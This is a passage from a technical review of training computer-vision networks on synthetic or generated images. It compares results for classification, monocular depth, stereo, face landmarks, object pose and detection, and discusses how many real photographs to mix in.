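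Odunlami and colleagues prove that accuracy on synthetic images carries over to real ones if the labels are right and the generator produces every kind of real image often enough. For example, suppose that no kind of image is more than five times as common in reality as in the generator's output. A classifier within 2 points of the best possible accuracy on generated images is then within 10 points of the best possible on real ones. There is no such limit if the generator never produces some kinds of real image, which is one reason coverage matters.

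Texture is a second weakness. To test it, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on depth maps estimated from the images, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. Another set could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show texture but no overall shape. The gap between generated and real training images was much smaller for shape than for texture. It was also larger for fine detail than for broad gradations of light. Detailed captions improved shape and coverage, especially for the newer generators, but they hardly improved texture. (These captions also came from real photographs.)

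The autoencoder causes some of the damage to fine detail. Training on real photographs that it had compressed and expanded lowered accuracy from 73.0% to about 70%. When the images contained only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37%. But the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did equally well in this test, so they can't explain why Flux's images were so much worse for training.

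### Restoring diversity

All thirteen generators ran at a guidance scale of 2, except perhaps where a fast model has its own fixed setting. Fan and colleagues had found that the best scale differs between models, so part of the decline could come from the settings. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Fast and Useful*, which compares Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the slow base version of the much newer FLUX.2-klein, both without extra guidance (w = 1). On 200 classes, the newer model's images gave the better classifier, with 48.1% accuracy against 45.7%. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and more images per class, the older model was ahead again, with 44.1% against 37.2%. Lower guidance therefore removes much of the newer model's disadvantage, but not all of it.

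The "turbo" models in the table are distilled, meaning that they learned to imitate a slower model in a few large steps. Distillation cut the accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated images from 30.5% to 10.3% for SDXL and from 28.2% to 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 large. Because distilled models are faster, they are the ones a team would most like to use for a large dataset.

Bartkowiak and colleagues repaired such models with a small change. The first steps largely settle an image's composition, and strong guidance does most of its harm there. Their procedure has four stages:

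1. Run the slow base model without extra guidance from many random starts, and save each half-finished image.
2. Train a small add-on so that the fast model's first step leads from the same random start to the same half-finished image.
3. To generate a new image, use the add-on for the first step only.
4. Switch it off and let the unchanged fast model complete the image.

The test used 100 ImageNet classes, 500 generated images per class and a ResNet-50. The add-on raised accuracy on real photographs from 17.1% to 43.8% for FLUX.2-klein and from 18.3% to 43.7% for SD-Turbo. The slow version of FLUX.2-klein, without extra guidance, reached 44.7%. When the add-on instead learned from half-finished images made with the default guidance, accuracy was only 20.1%, so most of the benefit came from removing the guidance.

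The repaired model takes 0.10 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 0.57 seconds for the slow model. Preparing it takes 5.7 hours, so it saves time overall only for sets of more than about 44,000 images.

Better prompts can achieve some of the same effect. When a language model wrote varied prompts, the add-on's benefit for FLUX.2-klein shrank from 27 points to between 2 and 5, although for SD-Turbo it stayed at about 16. In one test on all 1,000 classes with such prompts, FLUX.2-klein did slightly worse with the add-on than without it. Bartkowiak and colleagues didn't test detection or segmentation.

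Diversity could fall further if developers train new generators on the output of old ones. *MONET* (2026) describes six generators trained on different mixtures of ImageNet photographs and generated images. A measure of how much their outputs differ fell from 0.59 with photographs alone to 0.47 with generated images alone. Using photographs for 25% of the training images restored much of the lost diversity.

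### Using the generator's own training images

However good a generator's settings are, the real images it learned from are an alternative source of training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images. Geng and colleagues compared generating images of a class with searching this collection for real ones. They searched the captions for class names, or used CLIP to find images that match a description, and applied the same 30% filter to both generated and real images. The captions supply the labels, so the real images don't need labelling by hand either.

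They fine-tuned CLIP on each set and tested it on five classification tasks. The aircraft results given earlier, 68.7% with generated images and 82.7% with retrieved ones, come from linear probing, in which a final layer also learns from the benchmark's labelled photographs. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on the other four tasks. On several of them, fine-tuning on generated images made CLIP less accurate when it classified images without that layer.

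The search found only 139,000 suitable aircraft images, whereas a generator can make as many as needed. Accuracy rose to about 72% with 500,000 generated images, about 33 times the 15,000 retrieved images needed to match it. Without the extra layer, though, the network trained on retrieved images scored 39.5% and the one trained on generated images 28.9%. Generated images apparently help a network learn what aircraft look like in general, but not how to tell the types apart.

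To find out why, the team added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which keeps the content mostly intact but introduces the generator's typical flaws. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, while on ImageNet it made little difference until it was fairly strong. But even aircraft images whose engines and wheels had been distorted this way gave better results than fully generated ones. Flaws in the pixels explain only part of the shortfall, so the rest must come from what the images show and how they are composed.

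### Can a generator add information?

Geng and colleagues connect their result to a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts that a task depends on, such as how many engines each aircraft has, D the generator's training data and S the images it produces. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; S) is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about W. The reason is simple. The generator makes S from D and random numbers, and random numbers say nothing about aircraft. Someone who has D therefore learns nothing more about W from S, and someone who has only S can't know more than someone who has both. If LAION-2B contained no picture of a certain aircraft, Stable Diffusion could only guess what it looks like.

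The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out generated images being useful, partly because the prompt is a further input. A generator that has learned "elephant" and "snow" from separate photographs can draw an elephant in snow on request, and the prompt can add the knowledge that such a scene matters for the task. Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations that are rare or absent in the training data, where a search would find nothing. The idea is promising, but they didn't test it.

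The theorem also concerns the information in the data, not how much of it a network learns in a limited amount of training. Training on flipped copies of photographs often improves accuracy, though the copies add no information about the world. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, tested this with generators trained only on the classifier's own training set, so the generated images could add no information either. They added these images to the real ones and trained four kinds of classifier on six datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, images from the three better generators clearly improved three of the four classifiers. The fourth, which was the most accurate to begin with, gained little or got worse. So generated images can help without adding information. But ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains with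 the same number of training steps and no generator.

The usual explanation for the best results with generated images is that the images were targeted more closely to the task. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) presents SynCLR, which trains a backbone on 600 million generated images, using prompts chosen to suit the later tasks. Geng and colleagues report that it can outperform a CLIP model trained on all of LAION-2B, although SynCLR's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on the same collection. After fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the base-size network reached 85.8% accuracy.

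This shows that a backbone can become very good without itself training on real images. But LAION-2B is a general collection, while the generated images were chosen for the tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of generating images from the effect of selecting them. When Geng and colleagues selected both real and generated images for the task, the advantage of generated images disappeared.

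The case for using a generator is strongest when nobody can search its training images. Most developers don't publish theirs, and when Geng and colleagues did their study, the Stable Diffusion 1 models were the only modern text-to-image generators with a public training set. Even a public set may be too large to use easily. Fan and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion takes up about 5 gigabytes, while LAION-2B takes up tens of terabytes and can take weeks to download. A hospital might also share a generator when it can't share its scans, although a generator can memorise and reproduce images of real people. In such cases the team can't use the retrieved images that did better in the experiments, so the relevant comparison is between generated images and photographs that the team could collect and label itself.

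## For which tasks is synthetic data enough on its own?

A network trained only on synthetic images usually does worse than one trained on labelled photographs, as it did on street scenes and ImageNet classes. For some tasks, though, the labels on real photographs are so poor that synthetic images can work about as well. The clearest example is monocular depth estimation, predicting the distance at every pixel from a single image.

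### Depth from a single image

Nobody can draw a depth map by hand, so real depth labels come from instruments or from calculations on several photographs. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes the errors in these labels. Depth sensors can't measure transparent objects correctly. Stereo matching fails on blank or repetitive surfaces, and methods that reconstruct a scene from many views fail when something moves. Many labels also blur the edges of thin objects.

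The team therefore used no real depth labels. They trained a large network, the teacher, on 595,000 synthetic images from five collections. The teacher predicted depth for 62 million unlabelled photographs, and student networks learned from these pseudo-labels alone. All the networks started from DINOv2, the backbone pretrained on real images. (One of the five collections, BlendedMVS, shows scenes reconstructed from photographs, so "synthetic" is a slightly loose description.)

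The usual score is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth. These networks predict only relative depth, so the evaluation first scales and shifts each prediction to fit the measurements. Standard test sets contain the same kinds of error as real training labels, so the team also built a test of its own, DA-2K. For about 2,000 pairs of points in 1,000 photographs, it records which point is closer to the camera. All scores are percentages:

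| Network | Training for depth | KITTI | NYUv2 | DA-2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, small | Synthetic images only | 88.9 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| V2, small | Pseudo-labelled photographs | 93.6 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| V2, large | Synthetic images only | 93.7 | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| V2, large | Pseudo-labelled photographs | 94.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| V2, teacher | Synthetic images only | 94.7 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| Depth Anything V1 | 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled photographs | 94.7 | 98.1 | 88.5 |

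On KITTI and NYUv2, the teacher did about as well as the first Depth Anything (V1), which was trained on real labels. On DA-2K, its accuracy was 9 percentage points higher. The team chose many of the DA-2K pairs because four models, including its own, gave conflicting answers on them, so the test isn't neutral. But V2 also did better in an outside challenge on transparent and reflective surfaces, scoring 83.6% to V1's 53.5% with neither trained on the challenge's images.

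Another experiment tested the effect of the labels alone. The team trained a network on DIML, a collection of real photographs with depth labels, once with the original labels and once with the teacher's. The teacher's labels gave better scores on all six test sets. Accuracy on DA-2K rose from 80.2% to 89.7%.

The choice of backbone also made a large difference. Yang and colleagues trained large versions of several backbones on the same synthetic images:

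| Backbone | KITTI | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.7 | 97.6 |
| SAM | 89.3 | 74.5 |
| BEiT | 81.4 | 95.0 |
| SynCLR | 65.0 | 46.9 |

SynCLR, the backbone pretrained on generated images, was the only one of the four to learn from synthetic images at both stages, and it did worst by far. This is direct evidence that the success of synthetic depth labels relies on real images in pretraining, though it isn't conclusive, because SynCLR's prompts were chosen with other tasks in mind.

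MiDaS 3.1, a depth network with a BEiT backbone, was trained on real labelled images. It scored 85.0 on KITTI and 98.0 on NYUv2, 3 to 4 points more than the BEiT network trained on synthetic images. Real labels may therefore still have an advantage when the backbone is weaker, but the comparison is rough because the two networks also differ in other ways.

Even the teacher made mistakes on things missing from its synthetic images, such as placing clouds too close and giving a person's head a different depth from the body. More synthetic images of the same kind may not fill such gaps. *D³-Predictor* (2025), which adapts an image generator to predict depth, found only marginal gains from enlarging its synthetic training set to 75,000 images, but much larger gains from adding pseudo-labelled photographs.

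For depth estimation, a varied set of training images can be more useful than one that resembles the test images. A network trained only on Hypersim's indoor scenes scored 92.8 on KITTI's street images, compared with 89.6 for one trained only on Virtual KITTI 2, which is modelled on those streets. Hypersim has three times as many images, which may explain part of the difference.

### Depth in metres

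Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, expanded the teacher's training data from five collections to twenty. The new teacher also starts from DINOv2. These are its scores for relative depth, with those of a student that learned from its labels on photographs:

| Network | KITTI | NYUv2 | ETH3D | DIODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, large | 94.6 | 97.9 | 86.5 | 95.2 |
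| New teacher | 97.2 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| New student, large | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 96.5 |

The student model did no better than the teacher overall. Training on synthetic images was therefore enough for estimating relative depth on these test sets, provided the backbone had already been pretrained on real photographs.

A robot usually needs depth in metres. A single photograph often can't supply it, since a toy car nearby can look like a real car far away. Lin and colleagues therefore combine the teacher's detailed maps with sparse or noisy real measurements. For each photograph, a program finds the scale s and shift t that minimise

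sum over measured pixels of (s × r + t − z)²

where r is the teacher's relative depth and z is the measured depth. Suppose r is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three pixels where a laser scanner measured 2, 3.5 and 5 metres. Then s is 5 and t is 1, and an unmeasured pixel with r = 0.6 gets a depth of 4 metres.

Wrong measurements could distort this fit. If the laser passed through a window at a fourth pixel and measured the wall behind it, the whole map would shift. The program therefore uses RANSAC, which fits many small random samples of the measurements and keeps the fit that matches the most measurements, so it would ignore the one taken through the window.

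To test these labels, the team trained a network to predict metres from real photographs, once mostly with the aligned labels and once with the original measurements. The scores are again the percentage of pixels within a factor of 1.25, but without rescaling:

| Test set | Aligned teacher labels | Original measurements |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| KITTI | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| ETH3D | 90.6 | 90.7 |
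| SUN RGB-D | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| DIODE, indoor | 82.4 | 81.6 |

The original measurements gave slightly better scores than the aligned labels on four of the five test sets. The aligned labels produced visibly sharper edges, but this barely affects the scores because few pixels lie on an edge. The teacher therefore adds fine detail, while the distances still come from real measurements.

Some systems described as synthetic-only also depend on these photographs indirectly. *Depth Completion in Unseen Field Robotics Environments Using Extremely Sparse Depth Measurements* (2026) presents a network that fills in a depth map from a few measured points. The team trained it only on synthetic images but started from the weights of the small version of Depth Anything V2, which had been trained on 62 million photographs.

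### Stereo matching and optical flow

With two cameras side by side, depth follows from geometry. A point appears in a different column in each image, and the difference, called the disparity, is

d = f × B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the depth. If f is 600 and the cameras are 10 cm apart, a point 2 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels and a point 20 metres away has one of 3. The network only has to find the same point in both images.

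This probably makes stereo matching well suited to synthetic training. The network can match a surface without knowing what it is, and an unrealistic texture can be as easy to match as a real one. Real labels are again weak: *FoundationStereo* (2025) points out that laser scanners measure too few points for a network to learn accurate, dense matching. Its team built a large synthetic dataset, with varied scenes and random camera settings, to train a network that should work on new kinds of scene without further training. Lin and colleagues used this network's predictions as training labels for their real stereo datasets, which suggests they considered the predictions at least as useful as the existing labels.

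The design of the scenes matters too. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (2025) compared ways of generating them and built a dataset from the best choices. Training on this dataset alone gave better results on unfamiliar test sets than training on many widely used datasets combined.

Real images may still add something. *Boosting Zero-shot Stereo Matching using Large-scale Mixed Images Sources* (2025) combines synthetic pairs with training data made from real images, including single photographs, using monocular depth estimates. Its network includes a DINOv2 backbone.

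Optical flow is a similar matching problem, except that points can move in any direction between the two frames. *FlowNet* succeeded with rendered chairs, but KITTI had so few labelled pairs at the time that this result doesn't show how synthetic images would compare with a large, accurately labelled real dataset.

### Faces and bodies

People can label a face much more easily than a depth map, so faces are a harder test for synthetic images. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft rendered 100,000 faces for *Fake it till you make it* (2021). They built a 3D face model from scans of 511 people and combined it with random expressions, skin textures, hair, clothes and lighting. Rendering took 48 hours on 150 graphics cards and, by their estimate, cost $7,200.

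The same network was trained on either rendered or real faces to locate 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth. The table gives results on 300W, a set of real photographs. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true landmarks, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. A failure is a face with an error above 10%.

| Training images | Error, common faces | Error, challenging faces | Failures, private test set |
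|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.37 | 5.77 | 1.17% |
| Rendered | 3.09 | 4.86 | 0.50% |
| Rendered, without random edits | 4.25 | 7.87 | 4.00% |
| Rendered, without label adaptation | 5.61 | 8.43 | 4.67% |

The network trained on rendered faces was more accurate, but only with two extra steps. One was to edit the training images at random, for example by rotating or blurring them or adding noise. The other, label adaptation, used a small second network to convert the predicted landmarks to the annotators' conventions, which differ from the renderer's. For instance, the renderer marks fixed points on the 3D jaw, while annotators follow the visible outline of the face.

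The adaptation network learns from pairs of predicted and human labels, so the system isn't strictly synthetic-only. It never receives an image, however, and it barely changed the results of the network trained on real faces. It therefore probably corrects differences in definition more than errors in finding the face. A company that can define its own landmarks might not need it. (Real labels also entered in another way, because most of the expressions came from photographs with labelled landmarks.)

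The second task was to assign each pixel to a part of the face, such as the nose or upper lip. The score, F1, is similar to IoU but counts correct pixels twice:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On Helen, which has 2,000 real training photographs, the network trained on rendered faces scored 92.0 overall, and the one trained on real faces scored 91.6. On LaPa, which has 18,176, training on real faces gave the higher score, 90.9 against 90.1. LaPa's larger number of real photographs may explain the different result, though the two collections also differ in other ways. The best networks from other teams, trained on real photographs, scored 93.2 on Helen and 91.1 on LaPa.

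Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), in *DAViD*, extended this approach to whole bodies. They trained networks on 300,000 rendered images of people to predict relative depth and surface normals, and to separate the person from the background. Their main competitor for depth and normals was Sapiens-2B, which is about six times as large. Its developers pretrained it on 300 million real images, then fine-tuned it on 500,000 synthetic ones. Both DAViD and Sapiens-2B learned depth and normals from synthetic labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether real labels would have been better.

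The tests used 2,272 images from Goliath, which show four people, and 1,195 from Hi4D, which show six. The two networks were about equally accurate on depth. The smaller one had a higher root-mean-square error (0.191 against 0.170) but a lower average relative error (0.012 against 0.015). For normals, its average error was 1.1 to 3.3 degrees larger on every test set. On two of the four test sets, it also did worse than a version of Sapiens the same size.

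Saleh and colleagues argue that the real test labels lack fine details such as wrinkles, so a network that predicts these details gets a worse score. When they tested this by blurring the network's output, the error fell by less than 0.1 degrees. Fine detail therefore explains little of the difference, unless a stronger blur would have lowered the error more.

The networks also failed to learn some things from the rendered people. One network sometimes predicted bumps in the surface where there were only tattoos or printed patterns. Another placed an adult's hand much too close to the camera when the hand was holding a baby, because it was so large compared with the baby. Saleh and colleagues expect more varied 3D models to reduce such errors.

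### Object pose

Researchers have long used rendered images to train networks to estimate 6D pose, which is an object's position and rotation, because it is hard to measure in a photograph. In 2020, the BOP Challenge tested networks on objects they had been trained to find. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025) describes a harder version, in which the test objects don't occur in the training data. The organisers provided more than 2 million synthetic training images of over 50,000 other objects. For each new object, a method receives a 3D model or some reference images and has a short time to prepare.

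*MixRI* (2026) presents a network for such new objects that was trained entirely on synthetic images. It estimates the pose by comparing the photograph with reference images of the object, so, as in stereo matching, it can learn a general way of comparing images instead of the look of particular objects. But the network doesn't locate the objects in the photograph. In the tests on seven BOP datasets, this was first done by CNOS, an existing detector that relies on networks pretrained on real images.

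The training data and tests don't show whether real pose labels would work better. That comparison is difficult on three of the seven datasets. *DLTPose* (2025) reports that ITODD and HomebrewedDB have real validation images but no real training images, and that IC-BIN has neither.

Where real images are available, teams still use them. *DOPER* (2026) starts with a pose network trained on synthetic images and adapts it to each dataset, usually with four real images in every batch of sixteen. In its experiments with pseudo-labels, the real images supply only boxes and masks, and the exact keypoints still come from the synthetic images.

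### Which tasks suit synthetic-only training?

One possible explanation for these successes is that synthetic images are enough when a task is geometric, people label it badly, and a program can model the range of scenes. Experiments that trained the same network on either synthetic or real images allow a test of this explanation:

| Task and test set | Geometric? | Synthetic-only | Real-only |
|---|---|---|---|
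| Face landmarks, 300W | Yes | 3.09% error | 3.37% error |
| Hand joints, FreiHAND | Yes | 0.77 cm error | 0.65 cm error |
| Parts of the face, LaPa | No | 90.1 F1 | 90.9 F1 |
| Street scenes, Cityscapes | No | 71.8 mean IoU | 85.0 mean IoU |
| Seven classes of fruit | No | 65.6 mAP@50 | 98.3 mAP@50 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | No | 45.5% accuracy | 73.0% accuracy |

(The results for faces include label adaptation, and those for hands are from the most accurate of the five networks that Zhao and colleagues tested.)

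Whether a task is geometric doesn't by itself determine whether synthetic data is enough. Finding the joints of a hand is a geometric task, yet training on synthetic images increased the error by 18%. Labelling the parts of a face means choosing a class for each pixel, as in a street scene, but networks trained on synthetic faces scored within a point of those trained on real ones.

Estimating depth from a single image also requires more than geometry. A network has to recognise the sky, for example, to assign it a large depth, and much of this ability probably comes from the pretrained backbone. That would explain why the choice of backbone made such a large difference to Yang and colleagues' results.

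Synthetic data can be enough on its own even when human labels are good. People can mark 68 landmarks on a face, yet training on rendered faces still gave better results than training on real ones. Poor human labels mainly reduce the accuracy of networks trained on real images. This makes it easier for a network trained on synthetic images to do better in a comparison, but doesn't make that network more accurate.

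The range of scenes fits the results better. Faces all have the same parts in roughly the same places, and Wood and colleagues could vary most of what differs between them. A street contains far more kinds of object, and a program can vary only the ones someone has modelled.

Synthetic images weren't enough in *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026), though the task is geometric and hand labelling is impractical. Its network predicts depth inside the body for a robotic endoscope. It did very well on synthetic images but often made errors on clinical ones. The team then trained a second network that also learned from 25,000 unlabelled clinical images, using the first network's predictions and the way light falls on the tissue. Living tissue may be harder to model than a room or a face.

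Synthetic data can also be enough for recognition tasks if someone can model the objects. The detectors that Zhu and colleagues trained on rendered truck-roof parts were almost perfect on real images, though the study didn't compare them with detectors trained only on real images. A manufacturer has design files for such parts, and every copy looks nearly the same. Animals and plants are harder to model because they have no such files and individuals of the same species can look quite different. A team covering hundreds of natural classes would have to model the variation within each one. A text-to-image model avoids that work, but it often gets the distinguishing details wrong or produces images that are too similar to each other.

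One task with many classes is a partial counterexample. On the art and cartoons of ImageNet-R, networks trained on generated images did better than networks trained on photographs when some of the prompts asked for similar kinds of picture. Here, the photographs didn't cover the range of the test images, so the result supports the idea that coverage matters more than whether a task involves recognition.

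However, it is hard to tell in advance whether a program can model the range of scenes well enough. The largest shortfall in the table was for seven classes of fruit, which seem easy to simulate. Even if a task looks suitable, a team therefore needs to test on some labelled photographs before relying on synthetic images alone.

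## How much real data should be added, and how?

A team that labels photographs to test a network can label a few more to train it. In some settings, adding a handful of photographs to the synthetic training images removes most of the remaining errors. In others, even hundreds are too few to do this, and the synthetic images help less with each photograph added.

### Five photographs in a controlled setting

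*SynthRender and I-AsSET* measures what one to ten photographs add to a detector for 32 industrial parts, such as screws, washers and pneumatic fittings. Each synthetic dataset had 4,000 images, 800 of them for validation. One dataset had random textures on the parts, and the other had materials chosen by hand. The table gives mAP@50 on real images, with mAP@50:95 in brackets:

| Photographs added | Random textures | Materials chosen by hand |
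|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 (82.9) | 92.5 (80.3) |
| 1 | 97.1 (85.9) | 95.9 (84.9) |
| 3 | 97.9 (88.1) | 97.5 (87.5) |
| 5 | 98.5 (89.3) | 98.3 (89.2) |
| 10 | 98.8 (89.7) | 98.7 (90.1) |

Detectors trained without photographs scored about 4 to 7 points lower on real images than on synthetic ones at mAP@50, and 14 to 16 points lower at mAP@50:95. Adding five photographs raised both detectors above 98 at mAP@50, but at mAP@50:95 they were still 7 to 8 points below what the original detectors had scored on synthetic images. The photographs also almost eliminated the gap between the dataset with weaker renders and the other one.

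Even five typical photographs here supply about 190 boxes, because each real image has 39 labelled parts on average. About four-fifths of the real images show each of the 32 parts once or twice.

The setting was also tightly controlled. One camera took all the real images, mostly with the parts near the centre, and the renders copied its optical properties and its usual distance from the parts. The light and background varied only among four set-ups, such as direct sunlight or a camera mounted on a robot. When conditions are this uniform, a detector can learn a lot about the other photographs from just one. The study has no detector trained on the photographs alone, so it doesn't show how much the renders contributed to the final scores.

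### Military vehicles

Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, included that comparison and used much more varied photographs. Their detectors had to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, several of which look alike, in pictures collected from the internet. The team rendered 12,000 images with many backgrounds, distances, angles and textures, and another 12,000 with little variation. These are the mAP@50 scores of Mask R-CNN, a standard detector pretrained on COCO:

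| Photographs per type | Photographs alone | With renders of low variation | With varied renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 28.1 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 54.1 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| 24 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 |

The varied renders added 32 points when there were two photographs per type, but fewer than 3 points when there were 24. With 24 photographs, the low-variation renders added almost nothing. Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on much more data, showed the same pattern, with gains of 30, 17 and 5 points. It reached 94.7 with 24 photographs per type and the varied renders.

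Most of the 12,000 renders were probably unnecessary. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) used only 2,250 renders of this kind, with the same photographs and a newer detector. Training on the renders alone gave 26.6 mAP@50. Adding them to eight photographs per type raised the score from 62.9 to 77.8, and adding them to 24 per type raised it from 83.1 to 87.9.

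The team also adapted a text-to-image model to each vehicle, using only the photographs already in the training set. Adding its images to the training set raised the score from 62.9 to 70.9 with eight photographs per type, and from 83.1 to 85.9 with 24. The model tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly from the side, regardless of the prompt. Giving it outlines taken from the renders controlled the angle and raised the score with eight photographs to 76.0. Training on the renders as well raised it to 82.7, close to the 83.1 achieved with 24 photographs per type and no synthetic images.

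### Balancing scarce and plentiful images

Learning theory offers a reason why the benefit shrinks. Besides their bound for training on a source alone, Ben-David and colleagues proved one for training on source and target together. The network minimises a weighted error, which *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) writes in this form:

E(h) = αeₜ(h) + (1 − α)eₛ(h)

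Here eₜ(h) and eₛ(h) are the error rates of classifier h on the real and synthetic training images, and α is the weight of the real ones, between 0 and 1. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty in estimating d, the bound is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h₀) + C√(α²/nₜ + (1 − α)²/nₛ) + 2(1 − α)(½d + λ)

where h is now the trained classifier and h₀ is the best possible one for real images. There are nₜ real and nₛ synthetic training images, and C grows with the complexity of the set of classifiers. As in the earlier bound, d is the divergence between the two kinds of image and λ is the combined error of the best joint classifier.

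The square-root term accounts for random variation in the choice of training images, and is large if a few photographs carry most of the weight. The last term accounts for bias. The weighted error of any classifier differs from its error on real images by (1 − α)(εₛ − εₜ), and the two error rates can't differ by more than ½d + λ. The proof applies this limit to both h and h₀, which gives the factor of 2.

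Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 1, ½d + λ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 synthetic images. The table shows how far the bound lies above the error of the best classifier:

| Real images | Real images alone (α = 1) | Best mixture | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.108 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |

Synthetic images nearly halve the figure for 25 photographs, but from 100 photographs on, the best choice is to ignore them. To see why, start at α = 1 and move a little weight to the synthetic images. The square-root term falls at a rate of C/√nₜ, while the bias term rises at a rate of 2(½d + λ). Synthetic images therefore improve the bound only if

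nₜ < (C / (2(½d + λ)))²

This condition doesn't include the number of synthetic images, so making more of them can't change the limit. Better images would raise it from 100 photographs to 400 if they halved ½d + λ.

The best α is small in the first two rows, but each photograph still has much more weight than a synthetic image. With 64 photographs, each has a weight of 0.11/64, about 19 times that of a synthetic image.

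*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) takes the theorem to mean that the best mixture never does worse on the target than target data alone. That is true of the bound, because α = 1, which uses only target data, is one of the options. A real network can still get worse, since nobody knows the best α in advance. Like the earlier bound, this one is too loose to give usable numbers. Because it is a worst-case guarantee, synthetic images may still help past the limit, for instance by showing rare objects that the photographs lack.

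### Mixing recipes

If a team simply pools its images, α is the share of photographs in the pool. With two photographs per vehicle type, Heslinga and colleagues had 30 photographs and 12,000 renders, so α would have been about 0.0025. They instead repeated each photograph 400 times, which gave photographs and renders equal shares. Random cropping, flipping and colour changes made the copies differ.

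Pretraining on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones amounts to changing α from 0 to 1 partway through training. Heslinga and colleagues point out that the network may overfit to the synthetic images in the first stage, which would give the second stage a poor starting point. They chose mixed batches because these worked best in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. The two methods can also be used one after the other, as they were on CamVid.

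Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *How much real data do we actually need*, had found that fine-tuning after pretraining gave better results than mixing. Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, note that this earlier study reported no confidence intervals and tested shares of real images only up to 10%. They repeated the comparison five times for each method, using 25,000 rendered street scenes from Synscapes and 2,727 photographs from Cityscapes:

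| Score (mAP@50 or AP@50) | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 37.1 ± 0.8 | 38.4 ± 1.3 |
| Cars | 63.6 ± 0.7 | 63.5 ± 0.6 |
| People | 35.2 ± 1.3 | 37.8 ± 0.6 |

Burdorf and colleagues conclude that there was no significant difference between the methods. For people, however, mixed training's lead of 2.6 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mixed batches with a fixed share of photographs are a reasonable first choice, and a team can add a short stage of training on photographs alone if it improves results on the validation set. On this evidence, the choice of method matters much less than the number of photographs.

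### Measured substitution rates

Burdorf and colleagues also measured how many photographs the renders can replace. They trained detectors on sets of different sizes, each with a fixed share of photographs, and fitted a power law to the scores:

1 − mAP@50 = 10ᵇ × Nᵍ

N is the total number of images, and b and g are fitted separately for each share. From the curves, they read off how many images each mixture needs to match the detector trained on all 2,727 photographs. Dividing the number of renders by the number of photographs saved gives an average substitution rate:

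| Share of photographs | Photographs needed | Renders needed | Renders per photograph saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,727 | 0 | |
| 50% | 1,214 | 1,213 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 1,137 | 4,548 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 778 | 7,005 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 908 | 17,258 | 9.5 |

The best mixture reduced the number of photographs needed by about 70%. When photographs made up 5% of the training images, the detector needed more photographs and more renders than at 10%, so the 5% mixture is worse whatever each kind of image costs. As the share of photographs falls, the number of renders needed to replace each additional photograph also rises faster than the averages suggest. Going from a share of 50% to 10% takes 5,792 more renders and saves another 436 photographs, or about 13 renders per photograph.

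Synthetic images replace photographs most easily when they contain what the photographs lack. People are the most common class in Synscapes, while Cityscapes mostly shows cars, so a rate below 1, where one render replaces more than one photograph, is possible here. To match the original score for people, the detector needed only 20% of the photographs. For cars it needed at least 64%, and at a share of 10% the rate was about 19 renders per photograph.

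These rates are also favourable because Synscapes copies the camera position and labelling rules of Cityscapes, and because the detector was pretrained on COCO, which has many cars and people. Small errors in the fitted curves can shift the counts considerably.

The vehicle experiments allow rougher estimates. In the study by Heslinga and colleagues, training on two photographs per type and 12,000 renders worked almost as well as training on eight photographs per type alone. The renders therefore replaced nearly 90 photographs, at a rate of at least 133 renders per photograph. The best mixture that Fokkinga and colleagues tested replaced about 240 photographs with 4,500 synthetic images, or about 19 per photograph. However, they also used 150 labelled photographs for validation, more than the 120 left in the training set. Including these, the total number of labelled photographs fell from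 510 to 270, a saving of 47%, compared with 67% for the training set alone.

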